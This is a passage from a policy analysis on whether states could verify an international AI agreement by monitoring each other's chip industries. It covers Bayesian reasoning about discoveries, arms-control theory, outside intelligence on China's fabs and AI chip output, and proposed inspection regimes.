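If the agreement doesn't cover the chip industry, State A also has no right to inspect it. Baker and colleagues suggest that when evidence about AI computing is ambiguous, a government could ask for an explanation, carry out a focused investigation, demand stricter checks or a temporary pause, and finally impose partial penalties. State A could do none of this under the agreement if it was worried about a fab that the agreement allowed. It would have to rely on its own intelligence, which Harack and colleagues expect to show only the broad shape of a rival's investment in computing and power.

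### What a discovery is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule can show how much A should learn from a discovery. Suppose A thinks there is a 10 percent chance that B is cheating, which here means secretly training a forbidden model or preparing to. A then finds an AI cluster that B never declared. If B is cheating, the chance of such a find is 0.6, since B needs somewhere to train but might hide it well. If B is honest, the chance is 0.01, to allow for an official's mistake. The probability that B is cheating is now:

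*(0.1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.87*

Now suppose that A finds a new fab instead. A cheating state would very probably build one, so the chance is 0.9. But an honest state would probably build one too, to supply its phone and car makers and to rely less on imports, so the chance is 0.7:

*(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.7) = 0.125*

Discovering an undeclared cluster raises A's suspicion from 10 percent to 87 percent, while discovering a new fab raises it from 10 percent to only 12.5 percent. If each fab were independent evidence, A would have to discover 17 of them to become as suspicious as one undeclared cluster would make it. A would actually need more than 17, because the fabs wouldn't be independent evidence when a single industrial policy might have paid for all of them.

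These numbers are invented, and the result for the cluster depends heavily on the 0.01 chance that an honest state would leave one undeclared. If careless record-keeping increased that chance to 10 percent, the same discovery would raise suspicion to only 40 percent. The chance can be low because the agreement obliges states to declare their clusters and gives them a reason to be careful.

An agreement could do the same for fabs by requiring states to declare every one. If the chance of finding an undeclared fab were 0.3 for a cheating state and 0.01 for an honest one, finding one would raise the probability that the state is cheating to 77 percent. Part of the difference between clusters and fabs therefore comes from the agreement's terms. But a declaration rule would help only with secret fabs, because a declared fab would be as ambiguous as before.

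### Distinguishability and integration

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that two properties best explain why states manage to control some dual-use technologies and not others.

The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on whether the two versions look different, whether states develop and deploy them differently, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. When uses are hard to distinguish, a state needs closer monitoring to detect a violation.

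The second is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. A widely used technology tends to be cheap and to sit alongside many others, so an inspector who comes to check one thing may learn about a great deal else. High integration makes states less willing to let inspectors in. The two properties together give four cases:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
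| **Easy to distinguish** | Best prospects for agreement (long-range missiles since 1970) | Agreements with limited inspection or none (warships, aircraft) |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Agreements with intrusive inspection (nuclear technology) | A "dead zone" with almost no agreements (cyber weapons, recent drones) |

Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 military technologies, some of which moved between categories over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a freeze on long-range missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans demanded inspections of both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch sites. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

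Five cases fall in the dead zone. States reached an agreement in only one of them, on biological weapons, and that agreement has no verification system. This fits the theory, although five cases are not many.

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall in the dead zone as well, because the difference between a military system and a civilian one may be hidden in the code. But a ceiling on training limits how much computation goes into a model, whatever its purpose, and a large run differs from a small one in chips, power and network traffic. The weak point is conversion speed, since a data center that runs finished models can quickly switch to training them unless something like slow links prevents it. Integration is high because the same data centers serve businesses and may serve the military. Large training runs therefore fall roughly in the "easy to distinguish, many uses" category,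 where states have often accepted agreements but restricted what inspectors could see.

Fabs do worse on all four tests of distinguishability. A fab that makes AI dies looks like one that makes phone processors, is developed through the same process, uses the same machines, and may be the same building. Converting one to the other mostly means changing the masks and fine-tuning production. Nearly every modern product and weapon contains chips, so integration is about as high as it can be. The theory would therefore put fabs in the dead zone.

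This extends the theory beyond its evidence. Vaynman and Volpe excluded from their data both the means of producing weapons and components such as microprocessors. They thought most of the excluded technologies were hard to distinguish and highly integrated. But they also noted that states have had little to gain from jointly limiting them, so the lack of past agreements is weak evidence that one is impossible. Some parts of the chip industry would also score better than fabs by the theory's criteria. EUV machines are huge and come from a single company, and HBM goes mainly into AI chips.

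### What inspections give away

In an earlier paper, *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), Andrew Coe and Vaynman argue that states often reject arms control that would save both sides money because inspectors checking compliance would also learn things that could help an enemy. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state could always prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere. Iraq obstructed inspections even after it had suspended its weapons programs, because its leaders believed that the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow them.

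Their model has a state A that monitors and a state B that could arm. In each period, B can pay a cost *k* to try to acquire new arms, and succeeds with probability *λ*. If it fails, A detects the attempt with probability *τ*. Let *G* be what B gains if it succeeds, *S* the total value that the two sides save by having a deal, and *δ* the weight that they give to the next period relative to this one. A deal can hold only if:

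*δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k*

The right side is B's expected gain from cheating, minus the cost of cheating. The left side is the most that B can expect to lose. B loses its share of the savings if A detects the attempt, and also if the attempt succeeds, because A will then see the new arms. The condition sets a minimum for *τ*, and so for how closely A must monitor B.

A second condition sets a maximum on how much B can reveal. The more B reveals, the better A would do in a war or an arms race, and beyond some point A would rather exploit what it has learned than keep to the deal. If the minimum is above the maximum, no deal is possible. If inspections revealed only whether B was cheating, there would be no maximum, and a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

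A needs to know how large a training run was, which is largely separate from what B wants to protect, namely the finished model and the methods that produced it. Much of the research on verification looks for ways to give A this information without exposing B's secrets, for example by having a sealed computer examine the records and report only whether they comply. These tools may not be ready yet.

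A chip industry is much harder to verify without exposing its secrets than a training run is. To judge how fast China was progressing, the United States would need to know its chipmakers' yields, how well their machines performed and which components they still imported. Those are the industry's main trade secrets, and they would also reveal China's weak points by showing Washington which exports to block next. A simple count of fabs would expose much less, but it would also be much less useful for judging China's progress.

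In the model, the long time it takes to build a factory also helps A, because a slow violation gives A many chances to notice it. Suppose that an agreement limited fabs, and that *δ* is 0.95, *S* is 3, *G* is 10 and *k* is 0.2. If B has a 20 percent chance of success in each period, A needs about a 50 percent chance of detecting an attempt. If B's chance of success is only 5 percent, because it needs years to build and equip a fab, a detection chance of about 5 percent is enough.

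But the model treats arming purely as an expense, while a fab can earn money. If B made a profit of 0.2 in each period instead of paying 0.2, the required probability would rise from 5 percent to 20 percent. It would probably rise above 20 percent, because a deal that stopped B from building profitable fabs would save the two sides less.

### Why factories may be the easier target

Some researchers think factories are easier to verify than AI computing, at least in the ways that matter most to an agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that nobody could secretly build a fab capable of making frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex. Even if simpler fabs became good enough, they expect those fabs to be easier to find than the clusters that could be used to break the same agreement. AI Frontiers calls chip production prohibitively hard to hide.

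Fabs resemble the plants that produce material for nuclear bombs, and a small training run resembles the work of turning that material into weapons. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on each of these nuclear activities. The plants are large, few and slow, so inspectors know where to go. Building the weapon is quicker and takes less space, and a state could disguise some of the work as tests of ordinary explosives. Inspectors would have to visit many military bases to rule it out.

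Training will also become harder to police as algorithms improve, while fabs will stay as large as they are now. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10^24 FLOP when the agreement began would take only 4 × 10^21 after five years. A developer could complete a run of that size in about three days on 16 H100s. The MIRI draft would not require permission for the run or declaration of the chips. The draft does restrict algorithm research, but those restrictions would be hard to verify because such research leaves even less physical evidence than work on yields.

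Training may also spread out. Scher and Thiergart warn that a state trying to evade a ban would have reason to divide a run among sites with a few thousand chips each, so inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centers. If that happens, controlling the supply of new chips could be more useful than trying to watch every computer.

These are good reasons to include factories in an agreement, but they mostly concern whether a fab exists and where its chips go. A could count B's fabs correctly and still misjudge how many AI chips they would make in five years. The count wouldn't show whether yields were about to double, or whether B's toolmakers could equip the next fab without imports. In the worked example, these unknowns accounted for the difference between 40 and 60 percent growth. Inspectors inside the fabs might learn some of this, depending on what the agreement let them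 see.

The case for controlling the supply of chips also depends on the supply chain staying concentrated. Koopmanschap and Barten expect it to stay that way for the next few years, but they don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. If China builds a complete supply chain of its own, foreign companies' sales records will become less useful for estimating how many AI chips it has. Inspectors would then need China's own production records even to verify the limits on training.

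## What outsiders can learn about a rival's chip industry

If State A had no right to inspect State B's fabs, it would have to rely on what it could find out without B's consent. Arms controllers call a state's own satellites, sensors and other intelligence its national technical means. For chips, governments can also use customs records, company accounts and the findings of firms that take chips apart.

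Outsiders have watched China's chip industry in these ways for years. They eventually discovered each development below, but often late. The dates are when public reports appeared, so governments may have known sooner.

| Development | When it happened | When the public learned | How | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC sells a 7 nm-class chip | From July 2021 | Summer 2022 | Teardown | About a year |
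| Huawei sells a phone with a Chinese 7 nm processor | Late August 2023 | Early September 2023 | Teardown | About a week |
| TSMC makes AI dies that reach Huawei through intermediaries | 2023 and 2024 | October 2024 | Teardown | 10 to 22 months from the first dies |
| Companies linked to Huawei build fabs in Shenzhen | From 2022 | Rumors in 2023, images in 2025 | Satellites | About three years to the images |
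| A state-backed team completes an EUV prototype | Early 2025 | December 2025 | Human sources | Less than a year |

Delays matter because estimates go out of date. If a rival's output is growing by 60 percent a year, a figure that was accurate a year ago is now about 38 percent too low.

### Buildings, heat and power

Satellite images mainly reveal capacity to expand. A fab takes years to build and equip, and its construction site is hard to hide. In 2025 the Financial Times published images of a complex of chip plants in Shenzhen that had been under construction since 2022, according to heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer*. Rumors that Huawei was involved in five plants had circulated since 2023. According to TrendForce's summary of the newspaper's findings, one of three sites near Huawei's headquarters belonged to Huawei. The other two belonged to SiCarrier,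 which makes chipmaking tools, and SwaySure, which makes memory, both start-ups with close links to Huawei.

The images did not establish which company owned each plant. DIGITIMES cites sources who think the plant identified as Huawei's was probably SwaySure's. If they are right, the plant may add to China's supply of memory rather than logic dies. The images also don't show how well production is going. In *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), Paul Triolo expected the Huawei-linked fabs to still be struggling in 2026 to reach commercial yields even at 14 nm, four years after construction began.

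Infrared images can help distinguish an empty shell from a working fab, which runs day and night and gives off heat through its exhaust and cooling towers. Substations and water supplies are further clues to a fab's size. But a wafer with no working dies takes as much electricity and water to make as a perfect one, so outsiders can't use this evidence to estimate yield. They also can't use it to tell whether a fab is making AI dies or phone processors.

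Even the number of wafers is hard to infer from power use. Chinese fabs may spend up to twice as many machine-hours on each wafer as TSMC does. If electricity use rises in proportion, an analyst using TSMC's consumption per wafer could estimate SMIC's output at up to twice its true level.

### Machines and maintenance

Customs records and toolmakers' sales figures are better evidence of capacity than buildings, because the number of machines limits how many wafers a fab can make. Brown and Khan used them to count 343 immersion DUV machines. Triolo reasons similarly about SMIC, which appears to have bought enough ASML machines to process about 70,000 advanced wafers a month, split evenly between two fabs in Shanghai.

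It is harder to find out where each machine ended up. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes networks of intermediary companies that sometimes conceal who is buying lithography parts. Auctions in China were selling older ASML equipment as recently as October 2025. Triolo thinks Huawei's fabs probably obtained some of their ASML machines through third parties. Even if a count of the country's imports is accurate, estimates of how many machines each fab has could therefore be wrong.

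A more lasting problem is that machines made in China never pass through customs. Triolo expects that by 2028 every new Chinese fab will be able to run with half of its tools made in China. Foreign sales records will then leave out much of the equipment in those fabs, including any lithography machines from the new factory in Shanghai. An agreement could require China to register such machines, but outsiders could not compile the register themselves.

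Engineers who install and repair chipmaking machines see more than sales staff do. In *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), Gregory Allen of CSIS told a Senate subcommittee that before October 2022, American toolmakers helped Chinese customers plan advanced fabs, installed and repaired their equipment, and worked out why production was going wrong. Industry sources told Allen that some toolmakers also did contract research on advanced processes. An engineer doing that work would learn how heavily a fab used its machines and which steps were ruining its wafers. Few other sources available without B's consent give such good evidence of output and progress.

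American export controls largely ended this work at advanced fabs. The controls were meant to slow China down, but they also removed some of the best-placed observers. Toolmakers can still help fabs that make older kinds of chip, and Allen saw reason to suspect that some customers had lied about what they were making in order to get advice on advanced production. ASML still services machines in China and keeps their operating data. The United States would lose this source of information too if it persuaded the Dutch government to withdraw ASML's crews.

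### Accounts and subsidies

SMIC is a listed company, so it publishes its total capacity, but outsiders can't tell from that total how much advanced capacity it has added. Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, reports a total equivalent to 1.12 million eight-inch wafers a month at the end of September 2026, up from 1.02 million a year earlier. Advanced fabs use 12-inch wafers, which have 2.25 times the area, so the increase equals about 44,000 12-inch wafers a month. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC's advanced capacity to grow by 15,000 wafers a month during 2026. The published increase is consistent with that forecast, but also with no growth in advanced capacity or with growth three times as fast.

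Epoch AI can estimate the output of Cambricon, a publicly listed Chinese chip designer, from its annual report, which states how many units the company produced and sold. Huawei is privately held and publishes much less, so Epoch AI has to combine other analysts' estimates.

Subsidies are evidence that a government intends to expand its chip industry, but they are a poor guide to when new capacity will arrive. Triolo reports that China's main chip fund has been slow to pay out its third-phase money because earlier corruption scandals made officials cautious. A second fund, which began in late 2025 and could mobilize up to a trillion yuan for chips, AI and other technologies, plans to invest over 15 to 20 years. An analyst who treated the announced sums as money already spent would expect new fabs far too soon.

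### Taking chips apart

A teardown is the strongest evidence of progress. Engineers measure the dies and the transistor spacing under a microscope, then compare the results with processes they already know. One chip is enough to prove that a process works, but outsiders can learn almost nothing from it about how many chips the fab is making.

The Canadian firm TechInsights made the best-known discoveries. Its *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* identified a bitcoin-mining chip as SMIC's first 7 nm-class product. Tom's Hardware's *China's SMIC Shipping 7nm Chips, Reportedly Copied TSMC's Tech* reported that the chip had been on sale since July 2021 and looked like a close copy of TSMC's work. TechInsights' *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment* reaffirmed the finding after further analysis.

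Some specialists were less surprised than the public. Clarke pointed out in *Misplaced outrage over near-7nm SMIC chip* that the industry had long known that customers had completed designs for this process. Others disputed the 7 nm label. In *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, Jones (2022) compared three standard spacings with those of TSMC's 10 nm process and found that two were the same and the third was larger. An agreement that limited fabs by node name would lead to the same dispute, even if both governments had identical measurements.

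The bitcoin chip also left open whether SMIC could make a more complicated chip. Outsiders learned that it could in 2023, from Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone. Huawei advertised the phone's satellite calls but disclosed nothing about the power of its processor, as Reuters' *Teardown of Huawei's new phone shows China's chip breakthrough* (2023) noted. TechInsights found within 24 hours that SMIC had made the processor with a second-generation 7 nm process, according to Design & Reuse's *TechInsights Finds SMIC 7nm (N+2) in Huawei Mate 60 Pro* (2023). TechInsights' fuller analysis, *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow Analysis*, confirmed that the process could produce the built-in memory that a complete phone processor needs.

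The public learned this about a week after the phone went on sale. But SMIC must have been making the processor for some time before the launch, since Huawei needed stock. The discovery was quick because anyone could buy the phone. AI chips mostly go straight into data centers, and a state that wanted to conceal a new process could keep the chips off the market.

In October 2024 TechInsights found a TSMC-made die inside Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chip. TechInsights told TSMC, which informed the US government, according to the Taipei Times (2024). Export controls had barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei. According to two unnamed people cited in The Japan Times (2025), the die matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese design company, and TSMC faced a possible penalty of $1 billion or more. TSMC had complete records of what it made, but those records did not show that Huawei was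 the real customer.

Outsiders took longer to learn how many dies Huawei had received, and the number is still disputed. Officials put it at more than 2 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, while McGuire says TSMC made nearly 3 million in 2023 and 2024. The 910B's successor, the Ascend 910C, uses two dies, so the difference of almost a million dies would be enough for nearly 500,000 910Cs, which is more than some estimates of Huawei's total AI chip production in 2025.

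Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that a teardown of several samples found TSMC dies in the 910C. Analysts could not tell from those samples what share of Huawei's chips contained foreign parts, so they still don't know how many AI dies SMIC itself made in those years.

### Human sources and the EUV prototype

None of these methods found the EUV prototype. It almost fills a factory floor, but satellite images don't show the inside of a building, and the machine had not produced any working chips for TechInsights to examine. Reuters learned of it from two people who knew about the project. They said a team of former ASML engineers had completed the machine in early 2025 and that it could generate EUV light.

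The project's security rules were meant to prevent such leaks. Recruits worked under false names. Huawei kept its teams apart, so few employees knew the scope of the work, and staff on chip projects often slept on site during the week. According to Reuters, the prototype already existed in April 2025, when ASML's chief executive said that China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV technology. That could still be right, because a working prototype is still far from a machine that prints chips in volume. The Chinese government wants chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

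Outsiders have been unable to confirm much of this. Triolo thinks the team probably did generate EUV light, but says industry observers had seen no independent proof. Some of them believed a prototype had been complete since about early 2024, and that SiCarrier had already had it for a year. In October 2026 Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China is developing EUV machines, as *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026) reports. He did not say when one would be ready.

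Public documents offered some clues to the effort. ASML's former head of light source technology now leads a team in Shanghai that filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. An optics institute in Changchun, which helped get the prototype working, advertised uncapped salaries for lithography researchers. Patents and advertisements can show what a country is trying to build and who is involved, but they reveal little about how well the technology works, and a government could easily stop publishing them.

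A foreign government could learn more from someone with access to Huawei's production records than from all the satellite images of Huawei's factories. But that person could be lying, mistaken or controlled by Chinese intelligence. Triolo warns that hype, rumor and disinformation affect what outsiders hear about Huawei's chip projects.

### When outsiders expect too much

Some Chinese fabs have never made a chip. Wuhan Hongxin, founded in 2017, planned to spend nearly $20 billion on a plant for 14 nm and 7 nm production and hired a former TSMC executive to run it. It ran out of money in 2020. By then it had mortgaged its one advanced ASML machine, which it had not yet used. Anyone who relied on announced investment, satellite images or machine imports would have counted the plant as future capacity.

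SiCarrier has revealed both more and less than outsiders expected. The company was unknown until it presented 13 types of chipmaking equipment at a trade show in March 2025, according to MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. By October, it was rumored to be about to reveal an EUV breakthrough, and a Shenzhen official encouraged the rumors with a video that went viral. SiCarrier then showed, among other things, software that some media described as a tool for designing chips. Triolo explains that it was for designing circuit boards and filled no important gap. A Chinese commentator accused SiCarrier and the city government of misleading people to raise the value of the company's future shares.

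Forecasts of China's HBM supply are often too high because they count capacity or total output instead of usable stacks. Triolo distinguishes between the capacity to make suitable memory dies, the capacity to stack them, and the number of finished stacks that pass a customer's tests. Only a fifth of CXMT's HBM3 output is usable, so an analyst who counted all of it would get a figure five times too high.

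These errors could also damage an agreement. If State A mistook a bankrupt fab or a publicity stunt for real growth, it might withdraw even though State B was falling behind.

### Growing secrecy

Outsiders can see less of China's chip industry than they could a few years ago. In May 2024 the Chinese Semiconductor Industry Association warned people in the industry not to disclose technical information to the media or outside consultants, as Triolo reported in an earlier article, *The Evolution of China’s Semiconductor Industry under U.S. Export Controls*. He compared this to how Chinese developers stopped announcing new supercomputers after Washington imposed export controls on them in 2015. China's commerce ministry has since put TechInsights on its Unreliable Entities List over its reports on the TSMC dies, which could make it harder for the firm to obtain Chinese chips.

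Production may also move to places that are harder to observe. Triolo describes two competing groups of companies, one around SMIC and one around Huawei. Outsiders know roughly which machines SMIC has and how it has used them. Huawei's group includes about two thousand companies and some thirty organizations working on lithography, many of which publish little. If the fabs in Shenzhen succeed, Huawei could move production of most of its advanced chips there from SMIC. Published accounts of SMIC would then cover a smaller share of advanced chip production.

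Triolo thinks American pressure has made the industry more secretive. He is a critic of the export controls and thinks they have failed, but the timing supports his claim about secrecy. If he is right, an agreement that eased the controls might make Chinese companies more open, though Beijing would also have its own reasons to keep a rival uncertain about its strength. But companies can't keep everything secret, since they must describe their products to attract customers. Huawei publishes specifications for AI chips that it won't sell for two years or more.

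### From wafers to chips

Analysts combine this evidence in a formula for the number of AI chips that a country's fabs can supply:

*chips per year = 12 × wafer starts per month × dies per wafer × yield × share used for AI ÷ dies per chip*

The result is a ceiling. Every chip also needs memory and packaging, so actual output is whatever the scarcest of the three allows.

Suppose that 80 dies fit on a wafer, which is about right for the large dies in the Ascend 910C, and that each chip uses two. An analyst has only ranges for the other inputs:

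| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer starts per month | 15,000 | 25,000 |
| Yield | 20% | 50% |
| Share used for AI | 30% | 70% |
| **Chips per year** | **430,000** | **4.2 million** |

The highest estimate is almost ten times the lowest, although no single input varies by more than a factor of 2.5. The three inputs are unlikely to all be at their lowest or all at their highest. If each input's range has a 90 percent chance of containing the true value, and the errors are independent, the 90 percent range for output is roughly 700,000 to 2.6 million, which is still a factor of almost 4.

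Wafer starts are the easiest of the three to estimate from outside, because satellite images, machine imports and company accounts all provide evidence. They also contribute the least to the uncertainty. An exact count of wafer starts would reduce the factor only from 3.9 to 3.5. Knowing the exact yield would reduce it to 2.7, but only people with access to production records know the yield. The share used for AI is almost as important as the yield, and a fab's owner can change that share within months.

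Outsiders can estimate dies per wafer more reliably, because engineers can measure a die once they have the chip. But a new chip design can sharply change output without any new machines. According to Epoch AI, Huawei reduced the size of its dies from about 665 square millimeters in the 910C to about 400 in the Ascend 950, probably to improve yield. Smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) cites an estimate by Mizuho Securities that the 910C's yield was about 30 percent.

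If defects are scattered at random, yield falls exponentially as a die gets larger:

*yield = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)*

A yield of 30 percent on a 6.65 cm² die implies 0.18 defects per square centimeter. At the same defect density, a 4 cm² die would have a yield of 48 percent. About 140 of these smaller dies fit on a wafer, so each wafer would provide 68 good dies instead of 24. Huawei could make almost three times as many chips from the same number of wafers without any change visible from outside the fab, though each 950 has somewhat less computing power on paper than a 910C.

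Wafer estimates vary widely. SemiAnalysis put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month for the end of 2025. The Wall Street Journal gives about 30,000 for China in 2025, according to 世界新聞網's *華為逆襲 今年AI晶片出貨將倍增*. Tom's Hardware describes a fivefold expansion to 100,000 wafers, which implies a starting point of 20,000. Part of the difference may come from measuring at different times or counting different nodes.

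Forecasts of growth vary even more. The Journal reports that Chinese chipmakers plan to reach more than 500,000 advanced wafers a month by 2030. That would require growth of about 75 percent a year, while SemiAnalysis's forecast for SMIC implies a third a year. The plan may well fail, but satellite images from 2026 can't show whether fabs due in 2029 will open on time.

Triolo estimates that China could make at most 3 million AI chips in 2026, based on 100,000 wafers for the year with 30 good dies each. But he also expects China to have capacity for nearly 100,000 advanced wafers every month by the end of 2026. His upper bound therefore assumes that only about a twelfth of a year's output at that rate goes to AI chips. He acknowledges that output could be much higher if SMIC used all its advanced tools for AI processors.

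### Counting memory instead

When memory is scarcer than logic dies, analysts can count memory and ignore most of the formula. Epoch AI reached its figure of 1.5 million Huawei chips for 2026 by adding up the chips that each source of memory could support. These sources included foreign HBM that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025, enough for 430,000 chips, and newly smuggled HBM, enough for 80,000. The total matches a figure that people familiar with Huawei's plans gave to the Wall Street Journal.

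The match is weaker evidence than it appears, because half of each total may come from the same Huawei production plan. Epoch AI took its figure of 750,000 chips with slower memory from a press report of Huawei's production target, and the Journal's sources also said Huawei planned to make 750,000 Ascend 950s. If Huawei missed its target, both estimates would be too high.

Memory counts also work best while China depends on imports, because foreign companies have records of what they sold. For example, Chinese firms stockpiled about 11.4 million HBM stacks from Samsung before controls tightened, according to TechPowerUp (2025). Once CXMT supplies most of China's HBM, analysts will have to estimate CXMT's wafers and yields instead, with the same problems as for logic dies.

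### Estimates for a single year

Competent analysts' estimates for 2025 differ widely. McGuire collected several, and IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* adds one from Bloomberg, whose sources said that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025.

| Estimate from | Chips in 2025 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 | AI chips made by China |
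| SemiAnalysis, as cited by McGuire | 200,000–300,000 | Finished Huawei chips, limited by HBM |
| Bloomberg's sources | About 300,000 | Ascend 910C only |
| Sources familiar with Huawei's plans | 300,000–400,000 | AI chips |
| Mizuho Securities | 700,000 | All models of the Ascend 910 |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | All Ascend chips |
| TechPowerUp | 805,000 | 910Cs that the supply of logic dies would allow |

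The highest estimate is four times the lowest. Some of the gap comes from different definitions. A 910C contains two dies and a 910B only one, so the same supply of dies could make twice as many 910Bs as 910Cs. A count of chips made entirely in China would leave out chips with TSMC dies, which may have been the majority.

Memory probably explains more of the gap. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could have as many as 1.5 million dies in 2025, enough for 750,000 910Cs, which is close to the highest estimates in the table. But it expected Huawei to finish fewer than half that many because HBM was scarce. Analysts with low estimates may therefore have agreed with the others about the fabs but disagreed about how much foreign memory Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled.

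Expert estimates also changed quickly. In December 2025, McGuire used 800,000 chips as a deliberately aggressive assumption for Huawei's production that year. Less than a year later, Epoch AI published 800,000 as its own estimate. If Epoch AI is right, Huawei made four times as many chips as an American government relying on the Commerce Department's figure would have expected.

### Could intelligence agencies do better?

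Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, is much more optimistic. He thinks American and Chinese intelligence agencies will probably find it easy to estimate the other side's total number of chips to within 5 percent, mainly because he doesn't expect either government to start actively hiding chips until quite late, so ordinary business records will exist.

One person who replied to Greenblatt pointed to the wide gaps between public estimates of Huawei's production, and doubted that agencies would do better than independent researchers in the next few years. Small errors could also have large effects. Suppose two countries agreed to destroy 90 percent of their chips, but one had hidden 5 percent of its stock. It would keep the hidden chips plus a tenth of the other 95 percent, for a total of 14.5 percent of its original stock. That is 45 percent more than the agreement allowed.

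Outsiders could plausibly count American chips to within 5 percent. Nvidia publishes its revenue every quarter, and Epoch AI used those accounts to estimate how many chips it had sold outside China. For the Blackwell generation, Epoch AI estimated 2.54 million, which was 15 percent below Nvidia's own figure of 3 million. For the previous generation, it estimated 4.3 million, compared with Nvidia's 4 million. The errors ran in opposite directions, so the combined total was only 2 percent too low. But Epoch AI had used Nvidia's disclosure to adjust some of the prices in its model, so this was not a fully independent test. China might also refuse to trust production records from American companies.

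Chinese chips are much harder to count. ChinaTalk's median estimate is 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Five percent of that is 140,000, but its range for smuggled chips alone spans more than a million. Greenblatt's assumption about hiding is already partly wrong, because smugglers and Huawei's intermediaries created false records years before any agreement existed. For most AI chips, including those of companies that publish accounts, the top of Epoch AI's 90 percent range is about twice the bottom.

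Intelligence agencies have methods that researchers lack. They can intercept messages, break into company networks and recruit employees, and one copy of Huawei's shipping records might be more informative than all the public estimates together. The Commerce Department's low figure for 2025 is weak evidence that the agencies estimate poorly. It was a public forecast, and the department runs the export controls and so had a reason to emphasize how few chips China could make. Nobody outside government knows whether the classified estimates were better.

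Even if Greenblatt is right, his claim is about how many chips B has, and State A mainly needs to know how fast B's output is growing. In the earlier example, B starts with 3 million H100-equivalents and has 4 million a year later. If A estimated both totals to within 5 percent, the first could be off by 150,000 and the second by 200,000, so A's estimate of the million chips B added could be off by as much as 35 percent. That is more than enough to hide the difference between growth of 40 and 60 percent in the early years of an agreement, unless A happened to make the same percentage error both times.

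## What inspectors could check inside a chip industry

If State B agreed, inspectors could enter its factories and replace much of this guesswork with counts of the lithography machines in each fab, the wafers it started and the AI chips it finished. They would find it much harder to judge how fast B's engineers were improving, or how well a new machine in a laboratory worked. Inspections would also expose B's most secretive industry to a rival, and State A would have to open its own fabs in return.

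### From the declaration to the data center

The main proposals each describe part of an inspection regime for chipmaking, and together they form a sequence. B would start by declaring every site that makes advanced logic dies or HBM, or that packages or tests AI chips. For each site it would list the machines, the capacity in wafer starts, the stock of dies and chips, and any construction under way. Scher and Thiergart propose such a registry, based on a study of which steps in the supply chain are bottlenecks. A's suppliers would have to make declarations too. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but probably could not sign as a state, so Scher and colleagues suggest a separate arrangement, like the one under which Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections.

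Inspectors would then visit each site and compare the declaration with what they found. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), an early survey, points out that a fab's floor area and number of lithography machines limit how many chips it can make. Brown and Khan estimated that one immersion DUV machine could support more than 100,000 chips a year of the Ascend 910C class. On that basis, a fab with 20 machines could make roughly 2 million a year. Inspectors could make this estimate without learning anything about the fab's process, although they would have to assume a yield.

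Wasil and colleagues also suggest looking for EUV machines, because their presence shows what kind of chip a site can make. This would work at TSMC but not at SMIC, which makes 7 nm and 5 nm chips without EUV. In China, inspectors would have to count immersion DUV machines, which fabs also use for ordinary chips.

After the first visit, inspectors would keep a register of each lithography machine's serial number, location, owner and service record. They could also attach a seal that would break if someone moved the machine. The service record would help inspectors judge how heavily a fab was using the machine. If a machine that B had declared idle kept receiving new light-source parts, it would probably be printing wafers. Harack and colleagues mention tracking EUV machines as a way to find every fab that could make advanced chips.

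Scher and Thiergart would use inspectors, cameras, stock audits and staff interviews at fabs to confirm that a site had the capacity it claimed and was making nothing unauthorized. Inspectors could often recognize AI production by eye, because each die in an Ascend 950 has about four times the area of a typical phone processor. B could get around this by dividing its designs into smaller dies, so inspectors would also need to take samples, which Wasil and colleagues suggest doing partway through production. If 1 in 100 packages labeled as phone processors contained AI dies, inspectors who opened 300 at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If B disguised only 1 in 1,000, they would have to open 3,000 for the same chance.

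The next counts would take place where the parts of an AI chip come together. Scher and colleagues would monitor HBM and logic fabrication, then testing, packaging and assembly. At each step, the numbers should balance:

*dies cut from wafers = dies put into chips + dies in storage + dies scrapped*

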